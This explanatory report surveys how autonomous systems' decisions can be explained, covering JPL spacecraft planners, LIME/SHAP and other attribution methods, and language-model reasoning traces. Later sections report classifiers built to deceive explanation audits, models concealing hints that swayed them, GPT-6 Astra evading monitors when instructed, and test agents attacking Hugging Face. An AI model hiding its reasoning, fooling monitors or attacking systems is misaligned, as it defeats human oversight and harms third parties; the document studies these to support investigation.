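*Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a two-year JPL study of how people would operate an autonomous spacecraft. The study's test case was an imagined tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. A signal from Earth takes about four hours to reach Neptune, and the spacecraft would fly past Triton too quickly to wait for advice.

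Operators of a conventional spacecraft know which commands they sent, so they can predict its condition and compare the prediction with telemetry. With an onboard planner, a small change in conditions can produce a very different but still correct schedule. Operators may also miss a fault because the planner works around it. If a battery weakens, for example, the planner might drop a few low-priority observations, and everything left in the schedule would run normally.

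Castano and colleagues concluded that operators need to see which tasks the planner scheduled, which ones ran, why they ran at that moment, and what condition the spacecraft was in. Operators also have to compare the results with many simulated missions, because a single prediction is not enough. Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, add that "why" means different things to people in different roles. A scientist may want to know what displaced an observation, while a power engineer may want to know why the battery ran low.

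JPL's existing tools could plot telemetry and check it against flight rules, but they could not reconstruct an onboard planner's decisions. The team designed several tools to fill the gaps:

- A plan reconstruction tool shows what the planner scheduled, what ran and how the spacecraft's resources changed, alongside the simulations that most resemble the actual events. It estimates missing measurements from the available telemetry and a model of the spacecraft.
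- A "downlink inspector" shows a task's priority, its place in the scheduling order and the times that each constraint left open.
- Planning tools, for use each time people prepare new instructions during the mission, let them enter goals instead of timed commands and explore the range of schedules that might result.

The study also recommended adding an autonomy engineer, someone who would understand both the planner and what people had asked it to do. Perseverance's team created a similar role when it adopted its planner. Waldram (2025) says in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that the role lasted about six months before other engineers took over its duties.

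Eight JPL scientists and operators tried mock-ups of the tools on two simulated Triton flybys, with competing goals and several faults to investigate. In an earlier poster also called *Operations for Autonomy*, Verma, Ingham and colleagues (2022) report that the tools supported the work and helped the participants trust the system. This is encouraging, but the participants all came from the laboratory that designed the tools, and people can trust a wrong explanation. A count of how many faults the participants diagnosed correctly would be better evidence.

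### Planners that learn their own rules

A planner trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, may have no written rule that explains its choice. Powell and Riccardi, in *Explaining AI Decisions in Autonomous Satellite Scheduling via Computational Argumentation*, tried to explain a schedule made by such a planner. Their simulated satellite could photograph ten places, analyse the pictures, send them to the ground or stay idle. The method treats each condition as an argument for or against an action, gives it a weight and adds up the weights.

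At one point the satellite sent down its picture of target 4. The closest alternative was to send the picture of target 7:

| Argument | Target 4 (chosen) | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, mission goal, picture ready, ground station in reach | 3.7300 | 3.7300 |
| Probability that the trained system gave this action | 0.9715 | 0.0276 |
| Arguments from competing actions | −0.6888 | −1.6330 |
| Total (published) | 4.0126 | 2.1247 |

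Powell and Riccardi conclude that the system made a justifiable choice. But the physical conditions were identical for both pictures, so the whole difference comes from the system's own probabilities. The method counts these twice, once in favour of an action and again as an argument against the alternatives. The explanation is therefore only that the system chose target 4 because its own probabilities strongly favoured target 4. The same is true of the second of their three examples. In the third, the choice also had a physical reason, since the alternative target was out of view.

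The method can still show that an action was possible and that some alternatives were not. It requires over 3,500 calculations for each time step, and Powell and Riccardi present detailed results for only three of the 9,000 scheduled actions. They used the system's probabilities partly to keep the number of calculations manageable, so removing the circularity would require many more calculations.

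Craft Prospect and GMV, working in the UK with ESA funding, have paired a reinforcement-learning planner with a separate onboard supervisor for OPS-SAT VOLT, a small satellite that will test optical and quantum communications. The supervisor, which engineers can verify, checks the planner's plans. If it rejects a plan, engineers should be able to identify the rule the plan broke. If it accepts one, they will know that the plan was permitted, but not why the planner chose it over other permitted plans. The mission was still in preparation in August 2026, so the design had not been tested in flight.

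### Where an exact explanation stops being enough

Even three constraints can be hard to follow. Suppose scientists will accept a one-hour activity at 09:00 or 11:00, the rover's arm is free at 09:00 or 13:00, and the radio schedule allows 11:00 or 13:00. Any two of these constraints can be met at the same time, but no time meets all three. Relaxing any one of them would solve the problem, so no single constraint explains the failure. With a dozen activities competing for the same heaters and battery, a complete explanation could take pages, and the planner might make a new schedule within the hour.

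Perseverance's team has dealt with some of this by making failures rarer rather than explaining them better. Heating sometimes took so long that an activity missed its permitted start time. If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of leeway, the planning software now adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, according to Chien. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred this to teaching every operator how the heating software behaves. As a result, the schedule contains activities that no scientist requested.

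The planner also treats its inputs as correct. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, six of them about activities that failed. He attributes more of these six to faulty heating data than to the planner's code. A trace of the search would have shown which heating requirement blocked an activity, but not that the requirement was wrong.

Explaining a planner's choice is harder when a neural network supplies its input. In the earlier survey case, the planner turned the vehicle because the classifier gave a fish school a low score, but that doesn't explain why the score was low. OPS-SAT VOLT's designers also plan to use a neural network to detect faults, and it could raise a false alarm to which the planner responds correctly.

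A correct account of the search also cannot show that people chose the right goals. In the energy example, it shows that the rock measurement was not selected because it ranked third, but not why people gave it that rank. Castano and colleagues proposed a tool that would link each measurable target to the scientific question behind it, which would at least preserve the reasoning.

People may also leave out a worthwhile activity before the planner receives it. The power model used on Earth to plan for Perseverance is so conservative that it often predicts too little energy for activities the rover could manage. Operators now mark some of these activities as optional and send them to the rover. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities. If operators had relied on the model and left those activities out, the planner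 could not have explained their absence, because it would never have received them.

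## Explaining the outputs of neural networks

Investigators can have every input, weight and output of a neural network and still not know why it made a decision. In the earlier fishing-boat case, engineers with the recording and the weights could reproduce every multiplication that led the sonar classifier to score the boat at 0.91 as a submarine. But a step in that trace might be that one unit multiplied 0.37 by −0.08 and passed the result on, which doesn't help anyone decide what to repair. In a trace of the Perseverance planner's search, each step refers to something people defined, such as a minimum battery charge.

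Engineers use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after the network makes a decision, usually with a second program. Most are attributions, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. An attribution leaves out most of what the network did, which makes it short enough to read but also means it can be wrong.

### Attributing a score to parts of the input

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For each input value *x*ᵢ, it gives the slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, or how fast the score *f* changes when that value changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that matter most for a given label. On a sonar recording, the map would highlight certain frequencies at certain moments. But a slope describes only tiny changes. If the boat's hum is so loud that the score has levelled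 off, the slope will be close to zero, even though removing the hum might change the label.

A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input *b*, such as silence, to the real input *x*:

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

A saliency map can look convincing but reveal little about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a test in which engineers replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of such methods, two popular ones (Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM) do not depend on the weights or the training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*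 (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do produce different maps when the weights are randomized. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when the task was designed to control for this.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. LIME removes parts at random to make thousands of altered copies and runs the network on each one. It then looks for a simple model *g* that gives similar scores, by minimising

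Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) penalises complicated models. Usually *g* is a weighted sum of a few parts, and its weights are the explanation.

LIME can expose bad training data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out test data. The explanation for one message highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME might similarly reveal that a sonar classifier relied on noise from the vehicle's own propeller.

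Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not fit a network that behaves erratically even close to the input. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. For example, removing patches cannot reveal that a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this source of uncertainty. Investigators can run LIME several times to see whether the ranking changes. Explaining one output of a large image network took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes, which is acceptable on shore but too slow aboard a vehicle that has to steer.

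### Shapley values for two sounds

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses a formula that economists developed for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose the fishing boat's recording contains an engine hum and a propeller beat, and engineers run the classifier with each one present or absent. The scores are invented:

| Sounds present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Hum only | 0.30 |
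| Beat only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.91 |

Adding the hum raises the score by 0.20 if the engineers add it first and by 0.71 if they add it after the beat. The hum's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.455. The beat's is the average of 0.10 and 0.61, or 0.355. The two values add up to 0.81, the difference between the score with both the hum and the beat (0.91) and the score with neither (0.10).

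For *M* features, the formula considers every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The values must sum to the score, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's value must not fall if the network changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating them exactly for 20 features involves over a million sets, so programs usually estimate them from a sample.

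The result also depends on what "absent" means. A network cannot take an input with missing features, so SHAP replaces them with values from other recordings. If those recordings were all of similar boats with the same hum, the hum would get almost no credit. Lundberg and Lee also simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, but a boat's hum and propeller beat are related because the same engine drives both.

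A single number for each sound leaves out the effect of the two sounds together, which an investigator would want to know. The hum alone raises the score by only 0.20 and the beat alone by only 0.10, so the other 0.51 of the 0.81 comes from the combination. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that when features are correlated, separate attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions, but attributions to groups of features can. For the fishing boat, a group attribution would give 0.20 for the hum, 0.10 for the beat and 0.51 for the combination, and the engineers would know to look for training examples in which the sounds occurred together.

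### Counterfactual inputs

Investigators can also ask what would have changed the decision. The vehicle follows a contact when the score is above 0.85, so they look for the altered recording *x*′ that is closest to the real one and has a score of 0.85 or less:

minimise distance(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≤ 0.85

In the invented case, removing the hum lowers the score to 0.20, and the vehicle would not have followed the boat. Removing only the beat lowers it to 0.30, with the same result. Engineers could then turn the hum down in small steps to find where the decision changes.

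Each result shows how the network behaves, because the engineers ran the network on the changed recording. But many similarly small changes may alter the decision, and the smallest may be a faint pattern of noise that no boat could produce. Real recordings of the same boat with its engine running slower, or without its net, would be better evidence than a recording with one frequency band erased, but collecting them would require a trip to sea.

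### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets, covering criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. One measure was the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one counted only the shared features that had the same rank in both.

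For the news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on fewer than 10% of the top 11 words under the stricter measure. For photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, produced pixel rankings with a correlation of 0.001. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed much better when ranking patches of the image, with a correlation of 0.90. They agreed partly because both blank out the same patches, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

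The criminal-records figures look better than they are because that data set has only seven features. Any two lists of the top five must share at least three, so the first measure can't fall below 0.6.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients describes the whole difference from a baseline. For the criminal records, Krishna and colleagues found a consistent pattern in which the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. However, users rarely choose a method according to what it measures. In a separate online study, 86% of responses indicated that people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. In an accident inquiry, a manufacturer and an investigator could each pick the method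 that suits them. Naming the method and the baseline before anyone sees the results would prevent this.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods disagree less. This would make reports more consistent, but two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

### Classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP

A supplier might want to hide what a classifier relies on, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how. LIME and SHAP base their explanations largely on how a classifier responds to altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real data, so a simple program can learn to recognise them. The deceptive classifier uses such a program to apply a biased rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to those that look like altered copies. As a result, the explanations mostly describe the harmless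 rule.

The biased rules in the tests used only race or sex. With one harmless feature as a decoy, the attack pushed the real reason out of first place this often:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (6,172 people) | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates (1,994 communities) | 100% | 100% |
| Loans (1,000 applicants) | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features, and the attacks had success rates of 67% for criminal records and 71% for crime rates. The classifiers built to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the openly biased ones in only 75% to 91% of test cases, whereas those built to fool LIME matched them every time. *SHLIME* (2025) tries to foil such attacks and uses Slack and colleagues' criminal-records results as its reference.

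Slack and colleagues assumed that the auditor could only submit inputs and read outputs. An auditor with the code could find a separate program that detects altered copies, but a supplier might train the same behaviour into a single network, where it would be much harder to find. Testing on real recordings is a better defence because the attack depends on telling real data from altered data. LIME and SHAP can also give misleading explanations of a classifier that was not built to deceive. It was not trained on recordings with holes in them, so its scores for such recordings may not reflect how it treats real ones.

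### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

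The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible networks must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

An example with one feature shows why the result holds. Suppose the only input is the loudness of the hum, and the score is 0.10 at silence and 0.91 at the recorded loudness. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.81. In one network, the score rises steadily with loudness and would keep rising if the hum got louder. In another, the score peaks at 0.95 just below the recorded loudness and is already falling when it reaches 0.91. Both networks get an attribution of 0.81, so that number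 doesn't show whether a louder hum would raise or lower the score.

With more features, the proof builds pairs of networks that differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about but have the same attribution. Any test that relies only on the attribution therefore obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is a test's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any network that has it, and specificity is its lowest chance of clearing any network that does not. If a test has a sensitivity of 90%, its specificity is at most 10%, which is no better than a coin weighted to report the behaviour 90% of the time.

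SHAP may still describe a particular network well if that network is simple enough, because the guarantee fails for the class of possible networks as a whole. But the investigator would need other evidence that the network is simple enough. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested give the right answer. They also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. However, they show that even for a family of simple one-variable curves, a complete and linear method gets the direction of the effect wrong at least a quarter of the time.

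They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. To find each feature's true effect, they changed one feature at a time and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image result matters less to an investigator because each feature was a single pixel, and an investigator would ask about a whole object or pattern, such as a mast or a wake.

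Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the network repeatedly to answer it. Their example tests whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, in a network whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such effects with no false alarms. At 10 milliseconds a run, this takes a little over three minutes. By their formula, a single feature needs only five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so investigators have to start with a short list of possible causes, such as the hum, the beat and the vehicle's own propeller.

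### LIME and SHAP on simulated spacecraft faults

Researchers can check an explanation properly only if they already know the right answer. At the University of Maryland, Narayan and Martin, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, arranged this by simulating a spacecraft and weakening one of its thrusters or reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the craft. The correct explanation was the commanded and actual force or torque on the affected axis. In the harder scenario, the spacecraft approached another one, either from the same starting point each time or from random ones. The results cover 1,000 flights with faults per scenario:

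| Starting point | Method | A correct measurement ranked first | A correct measurement in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | LIME | 36% | 73% |
| Same | SHAP | 49% | 82% |
| Random | LIME | 27% | 60% |
| Random | SHAP | 32% | 64% |

If two of ten measurements are correct, a random ranking will put at least one of them in the top three 53% of the time. This is only a rough guide because the number of measurements varied between flights, but it suggests that the top-three figures of 60% and 64% for random starts are little better than chance. Explanations were generally worse when the fault was slight, when it began late or when the detector received many irrelevant measurements.

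The explanations were also worse when the detector performed badly. This limits their use in an inquiry, because investigators most need an explanation after the detector has failed. Narayan and Martin explained only correct alarms, so the benchmark provides no evidence about explanations of false alarms. Their detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), not a neural network. They chose it partly for simplicity and suggest testing neural networks next.

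### Peepholes and other readings of internal activations

Another approach is to examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method of this kind, called peepholes, and applies it to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and tries to rebuild the original. This autoencoder has about two million weights and was trained on normal telemetry from four reaction wheels on a European Earth-observation satellite. It rebuilds unusual telemetry badly, so a large error raises an alarm.

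The alarm alone does not indicate what is wrong. Peepholes add three steps:

1. The program takes the data entering the layer that produces the summary and reduces it to 50 numbers, using the 50 directions to which that layer's weights respond most strongly.
2. It compares these numbers with 50 clusters found in earlier data and calculates the probability *d* that they belong to each cluster.
3. It multiplies *d* by a table *U*, which records how often each kind of known fault fell into each cluster. The result, *p* = *Ud*, is the peephole.

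Suppose an alarm belongs to one cluster with probability 0.75 and to another with probability 0.25. If 80% of the faults in the first cluster and 40% of those in the second were sudden steps, the peephole gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 for a step.

Capelli and colleagues injected five kinds of artificial fault into real telemetry: noise, a constant offset, a spike, a step and a change in the signal's frequency pattern. The autoencoder detected nearly all of them. When a fault affected all 16 channels, the peepholes distinguished the kinds well, except for the frequency change. When a fault affected one wheel, they tended to confuse noise with the frequency change and an offset with a step. They identified the correct wheel for noise and spikes, but for the other faults they were strongly biased towards the first wheel, so an operator who trusted them might switch off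 a healthy wheel.

Capelli and colleagues regard this as a useful discovery about the autoencoder's bias. That is plausible, but the reduction to 50 numbers may also have discarded the information that identified the other wheels. They tested the method on only one real anomaly, where it indicated an offset or a step, consistent with the telemetry.

The paper describes the added computation as marginal but gives no measurements of time, memory or power on a flight processor. The design makes the claim believable. The layer produces 256 numbers and the first step produces 50, so that step needs about a fifth as many multiplications as the layer. The program also runs only after an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is set below one in a thousand. Its output of five fault probabilities and four wheel probabilities takes up 36 bytes, which suits a slow link.

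Peepholes show which known faults the activations resemble, but not whether the resemblance caused the alarm. Researchers studying language models have gone further. They train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable. They can then weaken one feature and rerun the network to see whether the output changes. Without this test, they might mistake information that is merely present in the network for information it uses. Engineers could look for an engine-hum feature in a sonar classifier in the same way, but they would have to label it themselves, and many features have no obvious meaning.

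### Compressed models, unfamiliar conditions and missing recordings

A remote machine may carry a compressed version of the network its designers trained. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks a 20-megabyte network to 5 megabytes, but slightly changes its scores. Suppose the original gives the fishing boat a score of 0.84 and the compressed version gives it 0.91. The vehicle follows the boat because of the compressed version's score, so an explanation of the original would account for a decision the vehicle never made. Rounding also makes the score change in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods need a workaround. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual tests use only outputs, so engineers can apply them directly to the compressed network, though a replay may still differ slightly because of rounding.

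Explanations can also fail to show that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained in the North Sea may have no label for cracking Arctic ice and call it a submarine. SHAP will still divide the score among the frequencies, with no sign that the sound was new. Peepholes have the same weakness. Their probabilities always add up to one, so a fault that nobody had simulated would appear as a mixture of the five known ones. However, the program calculates how far the activations lie from every cluster before it converts the results into probabilities, so designers could save those distances as a warning.

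If the vehicle has overwritten the recording, engineers have only a label and a score, and cannot run any of the methods that require the input. As a precaution, the vehicle can save a short summary of the activations with each decision. A summary of fifty numbers takes up 200 bytes, so the vehicle assumed in the section on storage, which makes 2,880 decisions a day, would need 17 megabytes a month. Engineers could later compare these summaries with those of known sounds. They could not recover the sound or test what would have happened without the hum, so the vehicle should still keep the recording for any decision that led it to follow something.

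### Whether a simpler model would avoid the problem

Slack and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Lundberg and Lee partly agree, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The usual objection to Rudin's view is that complex models are often more accurate.

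For some telemetry, Rudin's advice looks right. In Narayan and Martin's simulation, a fault reduces the applied torque to a fraction of the commanded torque, and the detector receives both values. An engineer could write a rule that raises an alarm whenever the applied torque is less than 90% of the commanded torque. This rule would need no training, and the reason for every alarm would be clear. On a real spacecraft, noisy sensors would make the rule less reliable, and it would miss the slow or unforeseen faults that Capelli and colleagues built their autoencoder to catch. Even so, designers ought to show that a network catches faults the rule misses before they give up clear reasons for alarms.

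Sonar is harder because a short recording split into 100 frequency bands and 60 moments contains 6,000 values. A linear model would have 6,000 weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a decision to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. Engineers can instead calculate a few physical quantities, such as the pitch of the hum and the rate at which propeller blades pass, and put them into a small decision tree. A three-bladed propeller turning 180 times a minute produces nine beats a second, which an investigator can check against the recording. If the tree classified the fishing boat as a submarine, anyone could see which values it had used. But if the boat and the submarine had the same hum and beat, the tree would make the same mistake as the network. Its designers would have to test both on the same recordings to measure how much accuracy the tree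 loses elsewhere.

This approach is harder to apply to camera images. A boat can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any light, so a fixed weight for each pixel is useless, and nobody has a short list of measurements that reliably separates a boat from a buoy. Designers can still build a network that is easier to inspect. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier intended to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps of how much each patch counted changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights, so the maps depend on what the network learned. If a crewless ship mistook a buoy for a boat, such a map might show that the patch around the top of the buoy counted most. To find out whether the shape, the colour or the glare on the water behind it was responsible, investigators would still have to change each one and run the network again.

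## Using the written reasoning of language-model agents as evidence

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are as hard to interpret as a sonar classifier's, but many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the fishing-boat case, the engineers had only a score of 0.91 to explain the decision. A language model in the same role might have written that the engine sounded like a submarine's. Anyone could understand that explanation, but it might not be the real reason for the decision.

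### What an agent leaves behind

A language-model agent is a program that lets a model act by calling other software, known as tools. Suppose such an agent replaces the planner in the invented survey vehicle. The trace of its encounter with the unidentified contact would contain:

- **Instructions:** the mission plan, the limits and any later orders.
- **Reasoning:** a note that the contact is probably moored and that a turn to port stays inside the survey area.
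- **Tool calls:** a command to the steering program to turn 40 degrees to port.
- **Tool results:** a reply that the vehicle has reached its new heading.

The program feeds this text back into the model, which computes each new token from the text so far, so the written reasoning can affect what the agent does next. But the model does a great deal of computation for each token, and none of it appears in the trace.

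### How much text fits the link

Designers of remote systems like text because it is small. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, a University of Nevada study of 12 models, found median reasoning lengths of 827 to 3,818 tokens per question. English text averages about four bytes a token. The table applies this to the undersea link assumed earlier, which carries 1 kilobit a second for ten minutes a day:

| Item | Size | Sending time |
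|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, shortest median | 3.3 kilobytes | 26 seconds |
| Reasoning, longest median | 15.3 kilobytes | 2 minutes |
| Uncompressed one-megapixel grey image | 1 megabyte | 2.2 hours, or about 13 days' worth of contact |
| Trace of 3 million tokens | 12 megabytes | 27 hours, or 160 days' worth of contact |

The vehicle could send four of the longer pieces of reasoning a day, but not even one full image in a week. The reasoning loses this advantage if a rough picture is enough, because the previews in Murphy and colleagues' sea trial were only 2,047 bytes each.

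On long tasks, a vehicle could send only extracts of its reasoning trace before it returned. Young's models answered single exam questions, but the agents in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) often produced transcripts of many millions of tokens.

### Language models on the ground and on board

The model that picked waypoints for Perseverance ran on Earth, but in 2025 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American contractor, and Meta announced that they had put a version of Meta's Llama model on the International Space Station to help astronauts look up technical documents. This kind of assistant doesn't steer anything, and the crew can ignore it.

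Plans for agents that command a spacecraft or a weapon are different from both of these, and a plan is not evidence that anyone has put such an agent into service. Given military secrecy, a lack of public cases would not show that none exist. The experiments below used models that people reached over a network, and the results may not apply to a model small enough to run on a vehicle. At one byte per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 7 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the largest models Young tested, would need 671 gigabytes.

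### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Discussions of this evidence usually start with a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Young, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of fuller disclosure.

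Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, he counted it as influenced. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, with no strong link to size, and it also depended on the hint:

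| Hint towards the wrong answer | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The lowest figure matters most for a long mission, because an agent that runs for weeks keeps rereading its own earlier judgements. Suppose it labelled a contact "moored" on day two, and investigators think there is a 50% chance that this label influenced a decision on day nine, but the agent's written reasoning doesn't mention that influence. If the agent discloses such influences 35.5% of the time and never reports one falsely, the omission lowers the probability only to about 39%.

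These rates vary between studies, even for models with the same name. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time. Young reported 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% from Chen and colleagues. He attributes that difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of disclosure. When he used a different method to judge the same responses, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. An operator who quotes one disclosure rate for a vehicle's agent would have to say which hints and which judging method produced it.

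Chua and Evans also found that an older DeepSeek model, not trained to reason at length, described the cue only 7% of the time. Training models to reason therefore seems to have made their accounts more faithful. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions with no added cue. One sign is that a model answers yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a plausible argument each time.

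People on shore may lose most of an agent's disclosures if the vehicle saves bandwidth by sending only the final answer. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can work out from a trace what a model did or what influenced it. It is a looser standard than faithfulness because the trace needs to contain only enough clues, not a complete account.

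OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model answered questions about Astra's behaviour after reading its reasoning alone, its actions and final answers alone, or everything. Astra was generally harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning and from the full record, but easier from its actions and final answers alone. The main cause of the difficulty was that Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when both models reasoned at length. It remained in a test where a patient's opinion swayed the model's answers to health questions, because Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for those answers.

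The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Astra on competition mathematics without written reasoning. It estimated the model's "time horizon", a measure of how hard a problem the model can solve half the time under that condition. According to OpenAI, AISI's estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems had appeared in its training data. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though the style was compressed and more phrases had no clear meaning.

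Astra can also control the style and content of its reasoning text when instructed. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When asked to think about something other than the question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

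OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. These points bear on how dangerous Astra is, but they are less reassuring about whether its reasoning can serve as evidence, because the short and empty traces also appeared in ordinary tests. A vehicle short of power would probably run its agent at a low reasoning setting, where this problem is worst.

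### What outsiders learned from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' transcripts. The three spent six days at OpenAI and could read about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

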